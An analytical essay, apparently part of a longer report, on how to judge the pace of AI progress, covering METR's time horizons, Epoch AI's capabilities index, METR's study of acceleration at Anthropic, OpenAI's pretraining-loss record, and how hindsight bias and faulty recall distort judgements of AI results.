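Even so, the result is evidence against the seven-month trend. The bottom of the interval, 5 hours, is nearly twice the 2.7 hours that the trend implied. But 5 hours is also below the 7.5 hours that a four-month doubling time implied, so the result can't show that progress was faster in early 2026 than in 2025. Many people thought it did, because the point estimate had doubled in two months. Lee's more cautious conclusion, that the speed-up might be a statistical artefact, was right on the evidence available in April.

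### Criticisms of the chart

Nathan Witkin, one of the chart's harshest critics, objects to how METR measured the time people need for each task. METR timed few people on each task, found many of them through its own contacts, and paid them by the hour, which gives people a reason to be slow. METR tried to counter that with bonuses for speed and success. Even if people took twice as long as they needed on every task, the doubling time would be the same, although every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The criticism is more serious if people were slow mainly on the long tasks, because recent models' horizons depend on those.

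Gary Marcus objects that the usual chart counts a model as capable when it fails half the time, that it covers little except software, and that the time a task takes a person may have little to do with how hard it is for a machine. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which are several times shorter but have grown at about the same rate. In July 2025 METR applied its method to other fields and found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Most of these other horizons were also growing exponentially, though the one for self-driving cars grew much more slowly. Marcus is therefore right that "12 hours" is not a general measure of ability, but METR's evidence of rapid growth doesn't depend on the 50% threshold.

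The exponential growth could also come from the scale used to measure it. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, each taking people twice as long as the one before. A model that solves one more task each year will then double its time horizon each year, however small an improvement that one task represents. A benchmark can show this pattern only if its tasks cover a very wide range of lengths and the longer ones are harder for AI. Many benchmarks meet neither condition. METR's tasks meet both, so the doubling is real in human working time, though it may not represent steady improvement in some deeper sense. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, since an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should manage several months as well. If so, the trend line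 could bend upwards even if AI research was moving at its usual speed.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with OpenAI's records of its agents' performance on actual research tasks. At 80% success, the length of tasks that agents could handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Naam concludes that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real jobs. This convincingly explains why the levels differ. The difference in growth is weaker evidence, because it covers only four months and because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they give agents messier tasks as the agents improve, success at any given length will rise more slowly than ability.

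### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids human times altogether. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one level of ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The model's expected score is then

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty (*D*) of 140 and a slope (*α*) of 0.1, a model with a capability (*C*) of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, and one at 160 should score 88%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. Epoch AI set the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

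A ten-point gain on this scale always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so the ECI extends the odds scale that suited FrontierMath to many tests. But the formula assumes that multiplying the odds by the same factor always reflects the same gain in ability, and no one can confirm this from the scores. IQ has the same weakness, since the difference between 85 and 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the difference between 115 and 130.

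The ECI and METR's time horizons both started rising faster in 2024, when companies began training reasoning models. This is weaker evidence of a general speedup than two independent confirmations would be, because companies train those models largely on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and both measures contain many such tasks. Both might have sped up while abilities that neither one measures kept improving at the same rate as before.

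### How to detect a change of pace

The simplest hypothesis is that progress is a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *y* is the ECI score or the logarithm of the time horizon, and *t* is time. A speed-up adds a kink:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* · max(0, *t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)

The trend line has slope *b* before the date *t*<sub>0</sub> and slope *b* + *c* afterwards. The claim that progress has sped up is the claim that *c* is above zero.

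A line with a kink will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit may only be overfitting. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that one could use the extra freedom just to hit the last data point exactly. The post tests for a kink with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, as Akaike's criterion does, but with a penalty that grows with the number of data points. With 12 models and two extra parameters, *c* and *t*<sub>0</sub>, the criterion favours the kinked line only if it makes the data at least 12 times as probable as the straight line does.

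Choosing the date of a speed-up after seeing the data is a bigger problem than the formula suggests. Suppose progress is perfectly steady and an analyst tests ten possible dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. The true figure is lower because tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, but it is still well above 5%. An analyst who picks the date by eye has in effect tested all of them. Analysts can also choose the index, whether to count every model or only record-breaking ones, and how far back to begin.

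Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tries several of these choices. It fits eight curves, from a single straight line to much steeper growth, and judges them by how well they predict data left out of the fit. It also selects models in four ways. The first uses only models that beat every earlier release, and the second uses only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third gives every day a score by carrying the best score forward until a better model appears. The fourth also gives every day a score, but draws a straight line from each record to the next, so that companies don't appear to progress faster just by releasing models more often. The main conclusions were the same each time, and three of the four measures of ability showed a speed-up.

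Finding a speed-up on three of four measures is much better evidence than one well-chosen chart, though someone who wanted to deny the speed-up could still cite the fourth. The most convincing check is to choose the date of the suspected speed-up using something other than the scores. The release of the first reasoning model in September 2024 was a good candidate, and the later ECI data fit a break around then.

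### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published its most discussed claim of a speed-up on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. The blogger Zvi quotes METR's list of the material it received, which included benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of computing power and research efficiency, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews.

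The main estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The wider range is sensible, because the confidence interval allows for scatter around the fitted lines but not for doubts about the index or the choice of dates.

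METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Staff gave much larger numbers in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't mean an equal gain for the company.

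#### Unreleased models

The estimate depends partly on models the public has never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026, and an older model from 2022. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. Adding the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9.

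Zvi notes that with only the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to maintain, but they have to be dated the same way as the others. If the old models were dated by release and the new ones by the end of training, say three months earlier, a year's gain would seem to take nine months, and a steady pace would look a third faster.

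dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different sets of models. One version, with a jump at Mythos and a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well. The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters a great deal for the future, because a jump happens once. The chart's recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. A single jump of 14 points on top of the old trend would have produced the same total gain over the year, with no lasting change of pace at all. METR's data seem to rule out a jump on its own, but not a jump plus a smaller speed-up.

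#### Redactions and expectations

Anthropic could remove anything from the roughly 100-page report before METR published it, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

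Readers can therefore examine the AECI chart but have to trust METR for much of the rest, including the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up. That trust is easier to justify because, according to Zvi, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed things up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Keynes worried about investigators who come to the statistics with a theory to protect, but METR's staff seem to have given up the view they started with.

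Their surprise is weaker evidence that the speed-up was extraordinary. Zvi was not surprised, and points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. Few of the surprised people had written down a number, so nobody can say how far the result exceeded their expectations. Greenblatt is an exception, and METR's whole confidence interval is above the range he gave, though he was forecasting how much AI helps, which is not quite the same as how fast scores will rise.

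#### A late arrival of an earlier speed-up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist accepts the numbers but doubts the explanation. The 2024 speed-up in the ECI was almost entirely OpenAI's. The slope for Anthropic's models roughly doubled only in late 2025, as OpenAI's had earlier. Each company doubled its pace once, at different times, rather than the leading edge of AI doubling its pace twice. Nobody credited coding agents for the 2024 speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't also be the effect of large-scale training on reasoning, reaching Anthropic a year late.

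This argument supports METR on one point. The break also appears in Epoch AI's ordinary index, so it is not a quirk of Anthropic's version, which Todd guesses contains more programming and agent tasks. METR partly agrees about the cause, saying that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It also concedes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up. The evidence that might decide between METR and nostalgebraist is probably in the parts that Anthropic removed.

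### Predicting loss but not abilities

Developers train a language model first by having it predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and later by rewarding it for good answers. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model from the first stage, the base model, predicts text it has not seen. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it, the loss over *N* tokens is

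−(1/*N*) · (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)

A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, while a loss of 0.69 corresponds to 50%. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

By 2020 researchers at OpenAI had found that loss falls very regularly as developers use more computing power. Such regularities are called scaling laws. OpenAI used one to make an advance forecast for GPT-4. Soon after the training run began, it fitted the curve

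*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

to small models, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that would remain however large the model became. None of the small models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the curve accurately predicted its final loss.

Abilities were harder to predict. OpenAI also predicted how many problems in one programming set GPT-4 would solve, with good results, but admitted that it could not yet forecast some other abilities. Larger models had been doing steadily worse on a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did almost perfectly.

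#### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities they called emergent, meaning that small models lack them and large ones have them, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small ones. For instance, accuracy at adding three-digit numbers stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

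Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it earns the point with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
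| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column can rise smoothly while the right one stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave partial credit instead, arithmetic scores improved smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden rise in scores need not mean a sudden change in the model. A forecaster who had tracked partial credit could therefore have foreseen some of the surprises. But people who use a model to add numbers need the whole answer to be right, and that ability does arrive quickly. The forecaster also has to know in advance which task to track, whereas Wei and Schaeffer both looked back at abilities that someone had already thought to test.

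### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. In the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki matches losses with abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in steps. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

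Pachocki writes that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Yudkowsky put it more strongly in a comment that Zvi quotes, writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it. So even people who could forecast the loss did not forecast the abilities. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between losses of 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. This forecast has a measurable trigger but no definite outcome, so almost any impressive new ability in that range could seem to confirm it.

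In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a kinked line to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit.

The ratio is so large partly because the earlier slope is so small, and that slope averages two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in at most about a year, then hardly moved for nearly three years. A sevenfold speedup over a mostly flat period is less remarkable than it sounds, and the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was at least half as steep as the recent one.

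gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers what he or she calls the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power in a few months. On this view, the sensible comparison is the average since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, and the kink shows OpenAI catching up. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. It credits the fall mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only a smaller part to AI doing the research, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

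#### Whether the shape is real

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the sample of text is small.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the trend. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to hold more text and is harder to predict. If each token held 3% more text (an invented figure), GPT-4o's reported loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.88 on the old scale, and the model would have improved more than the chart shows. That could explain part of the flat stretch and mean that the chart exaggerates the kink. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token would remove the problem.

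The training data may matter more. A model trained on more code like OpenAI's will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it is no better at anything else. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on much more code, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text. Because of this problem, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose not to use loss on a fixed text to compare their own models, which they had trained on different data. They tested their small models on ability instead, and found that better data had contributed about three times as much as better model designs between 2019 and 2025.

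Loss also misses everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and made this one of the main objections to using loss as a limit on development. The Chinese news site behind IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports the comparison with AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
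|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, so anyone tracking only loss would have missed the 2024 speed-up. The faster fall in loss in 2026 also doesn't by itself show that abilities are improving faster, because gains from pretraining could be replacing gains from later training instead of adding to them.

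### Results that would settle it

One more record time horizon will probably not be enough to show whether the pace has changed. Suppose the trend line from o1, which doubles every four months, was right up to February 2026. If that pace continues, the horizon will be about 120 hours in June 2027. If the doubling time went back to seven months after February 2026, the horizon will be about 37 hours, and if it shortened to three, about 300. All three values would fit inside an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. To tell these cases apart, METR would need either many more tasks that take people weeks, with measured completion times, or several models that all fall on the same side of the line.

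Anthropic's speed-up is easier to test, as long as the company keeps publishing AECI scores and doesn't change what goes into the index. Its models should gain about 29 points over the next year if the faster pace lasts, but closer to 15 if most of the past year's gain was a single jump. The cause is harder to establish, but METR and nostalgebraist expect different results. If AI's help with research is the main cause and keeps growing, the pace should rise above 29 points a year, and other companies that use AI heavily should speed up too. If Anthropic was late in adopting reasoning training, its pace should level off, and OpenAI, which already had that gain in 2024, should show no second break in the ECI.

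OpenAI's loss is the quickest test. It would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, but would take nearly three years at the old one. If gw is right about catching up, the loss may still drop sharply for the next model or two, then should fall more slowly. But a slowdown would be hard to interpret, because some of the text is unpredictable and nobody knows how low the loss can go. OpenAI expects the fall to slow near that floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. That may well be true, but then a slower fall would not clearly count against faster progress unless someone first estimates the floor.

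OpenAI could test Ord's concern without a new model by scoring the same 13 models, per byte, on several other kinds of unseen text and publishing the results. If the early 2026 kink appears in every kind of text, it is not an artefact of the tokenizer or of one sample of code.

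## Judgements made after the fact

Rescoring OpenAI's 13 models on new text would work even for those released years earlier, because a stored model stays the same. But people's memories of what they expected from those models change. Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This tendency, called hindsight bias, can affect anyone who looks back at an AI result and judges how surprising it was.

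The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. He gave students about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. One group judged how probable each outcome was. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence stating that one of the outcomes had occurred, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

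| Outcome of the war | Probability from students who heard no outcome | Probability from students who heard that this one happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The figures in the last column come from four groups and add up to 170%, so the groups can't all have judged the passage correctly.

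Fischhoff found the same pattern with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who heard that an outcome had happened rated it more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds they gave it roughly doubled, and the increase was larger for unlikely outcomes. Hearing the outcome also changed which facts students thought had mattered. Those who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats.

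In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked them to guess how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the rise was 8.7 points. *I knew it all along* describes a later study in which he warned people about the bias and told them to avoid it, but they still showed it.

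People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months later, the same people tried to recall their answers. They overstated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened, and understated those they had given to events they thought had not. Many events they had called very unlikely did happen, but they remembered almost no such mistakes.

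Hindsight bias that doubles the odds people give an outcome can make an AI success look like weaker evidence of fast progress than it was. In the earlier invented example, AI had a 60% chance of passing a test if progress was fast and a 10% chance if it was slow, so a pass favoured fast progress by 6 to 1. Someone who doubles both odds after the pass will think the chances were 75% and 18%, which lowers the ratio to about 4 to 1.

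Hindsight bias also makes forecasters slow to learn. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that seeing the past as unsurprising could lead to many surprises in the future. A forecaster who remembers more or less expecting each new model has no reason to allow for bigger surprises next time.

### How large the bias is

Later studies suggest that the average effect is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable. Roughly, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than 63% of people who don't. The effect varied with how familiar people were with the task and was unusually large for general-knowledge questions.

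Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an estimated effect of 0.12. The database lists a second failure, from 2024, but its summary is so similar to the first that both entries may describe the same data.

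Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment about the results of scientific studies, which resemble AI benchmarks more than a war in Nepal does. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives an effect of 0.40 among 608 people. So hindsight bias is probably real for questions like those about AI, but it may not always double the odds.

Some of the shift may also be reasonable. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* cites research in which people's memories of their old estimates moved towards the right answers while their estimates for new items improved. Someone who sees what GPT-4 can do should conclude that large language models were more promising in 2020 than most people thought, but not that people in 2020 had the evidence to know it.

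### Two ways to explain a surprise away

After AI does something impressive, people may decide that it was bound to happen or that the task never needed intelligence. The second reaction is known as the AI effect.

The computer scientist David Gelernter made two such judgements in an article for *Time* in May 1997, during the match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue relied on many processors working at once. Gelernter recalled that this approach had been controversial, because some computer scientists doubted that programmers could manage it, and added, "In retrospect, it was a piece of cake." He also argued that people need a mind to do arithmetic but calculators don't, and that Deep Blue had shown the same was true of chess.

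By 1997 Gelernter also thought that a computer champion was only a matter of time. This had been far from obvious in January 1988, even to the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Scientific American (1990) reports that when he was asked that month whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied, "No way." Ten months later the computer Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen.

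Gelernter wrote about what "we" used to think, so it isn't clear that he had changed his own mind about chess. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter did change his mind. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, he said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

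Psychologists have found partly similar results in experiments. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford. About 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as morality and personality. Santoro and Monin had also expected these readers to give lower ratings to abilities that AI shares, such as logic and language, but the readers did not.

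### When a standard should change

Hofstadter may well have been right to change his mind. In 1989 Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books and "write the best plays". Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, points out that ten years after Deep Blue's victory, no computer could do the things on Kasparov's list. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million moves a second. It didn't have the abilities that people thought a champion must have, so chess was a poor test of them.

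Several of the creators of the Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles in Yudkowsky's story about eminent researchers, reached the same conclusion about their own test. One puzzle begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and asks what is too large. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The creators thought a computer would need common sense to get such questions right. In a 2016 contest no system did much better than chance, but by November 2019 one had scored 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), several of the creators concede that solving the puzzles doesn't show common sense.

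Gary Marcus, who might be expected to play down a success for language models, co-wrote the paper, but so did two of the test's designers, who had a reason to defend the test. More importantly, critics had objected before any system passed. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to one of the designers that the challenge would lead engineers to find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

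The timing of an objection matters because a test is easy to dismiss after a system passes it. Anyone who knows the result can decide that the system would probably have passed even without common sense, which makes the pass almost worthless as evidence of common sense. The pass alone can't justify that change of mind, or people could dismiss any test as soon as AI passed it. They need another reason, such as an objection recorded before the result, or evidence that the same system fails similar questions that common sense should make easy.

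Changing the standard affects how far AI seems to be from a goal, but not how quickly it passed the test. Someone can consistently say that AI solved Winograd schemas surprisingly soon and that solving them brought it hardly any closer to common sense.

### Experts who lost track of the present

People can also misjudge AI progress because they don't know what AI has already achieved. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares two rounds of the AI Impacts survey of researchers. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. In the summer of 2022, a new group answered the same questions, and only about 6% of them had taken part before. Alexander and two other judges then decided which milestones AI had reached. The table shows the median forecasts for five of the milestones.

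| Milestone | Year AI reached it | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |

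AI had already reached the first three milestones when the 2022 group answered. The median researcher expected AI to become a poker champion in five years, although it had beaten leading professionals three years before the survey.

By Alexander's count, the 2016 group expected six milestones too early and six too late. In 2022, AI reached nine milestones before the forecast date and none after it. The group had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon.

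The exact counts are doubtful because Alexander's tables treat two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, as reached in one comparison but not in the other. If AI had reached both, the 2022 group predicted 11 milestones too late. If it had reached neither, the 2016 group predicted only four too late and six too early, so it was slightly too optimistic. In either case, the 2022 group did much worse than the 2016 group.

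One objection is that these were trick questions. A researcher who sees poker on a list of future milestones may assume that the survey means something harder than what AI has already done. Alexander answers with five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. Those were not trick questions, but the median forecasts for them ranged from four to ten years. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because nobody outside OpenAI could be expected to know what it was about to release, but it suggests that the researchers would have given poor answers even without the confusion.

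Alexander suspects that many respondents gave whatever number of years sounded right for an easy, medium or hard problem. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates would have moved six years later if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. The median milestone moved three years later. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group may have done well partly because its usual answers happened to fit the next few years.

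Because most of the respondents were new, the survey can't show that any individual forgot anything. But it does suggest that publishing at a leading AI conference doesn't make someone well informed about the whole field. A researcher who publishes there may therefore say that a result came out of nowhere because they didn't know what the previous models could do.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

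Even people who use AI every day can be wrong about what it does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 real tasks in large software projects. The programmers had contributed to these projects for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

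The table applies the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The measured slowdown of 19% has a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could be small. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the developers thought they had made.

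The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without, so nobody could see how long it would have taken the other way. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking the AI's work. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

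Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the slowdown. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left AI less room to help, and they used the tools of early 2025. Programmers working on unfamiliar code might have gained a lot even with those tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect.

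METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate AI's benefit. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which the trial prohibited AI. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, which made their hours hard to count. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, and estimated a speed-up of 20%.

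The 2025 trial is therefore not evidence that AI slows programmers down today. Its finding about memory is more likely to last, because newer tools don't make it easier to know how long a task would have taken without them.

That makes surveys of AI's benefits hard to trust. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. They also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were taking longer with it than without it. The two studies covered different people and different questions, so both results could be right.

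But METR found other reasons for doubt. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR leans towards thinking its staff had learned from the trial, though they may have overcorrected.

### How to look back reliably

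Testers can rerun old models instead of relying on memory. METR notes that benchmarks are fairly cheap to rerun once someone has built them. If old and new models get the same questions, tools and budget, the difference in their scores doesn't depend on what anybody expected. Reruns can also show when an ability first appeared. If a model from 2021 can do something that amazed people in 2023, the ability existed before they noticed it.

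Comparing old and new models after the fact has practical limits. Companies withdraw old models, and the training data of newer ones may include the test questions. A new test can also exaggerate progress if its authors chose questions that old models fail.

Some results need a human judge, who should not know whose work it is. During the second game of Deep Blue's 1997 match, according to the Washington Examiner, grandmasters said they would have taken it for a great human player if they hadn't known who was playing. A proper test would instead mix Deep Blue's games with those of human champions, remove the names, and ask grandmasters to pick out the computer. Graders can judge essays, proofs and computer code from different models in the same way.

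To judge how surprising a result was, an assessor would ideally show the earlier evidence to people who haven't heard the outcome and ask them for probabilities, as Fischhoff did with his first group. For a famous AI result, it may be impossible to find people who know enough about AI but haven't heard the outcome. A formula can sometimes make the forecasts instead. In their back-tests, Farmer and Lafond used only the cost data available at each date, so knowledge of later prices couldn't influence the individual forecasts, though it did influence which technologies they included.

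When there is no forecast to check, the best evidence of what people expected is what they wrote at the time, like Hofstadter's 2011 email. Such records are rare for AI. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complains that people make vague claims, such as that AI can never reason, and soon forget what they thought was impossible. Carlini's remedy is a set of about 30 questions with definite answers. People give a probability or a range for each, and get an email every January until 2030 showing what they said.

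Recollections have some value as evidence, especially when they go against hindsight bias. *Language models surprised us* quotes Hofstadter saying in an interview that he had expected anything like a human mind to be hundreds of years away. Hindsight bias would have led him to remember expecting it sooner, so his admission is more believable than a claim to have seen it coming.

The assessor also has to report every result, including the dull ones. Alexander could do this because the 2016 survey had fixed the list of 32 milestones, which included folding laundry and beating people at Angry Birds. AI had done neither when he wrote, so his comparison included forecasts that were too optimistic.

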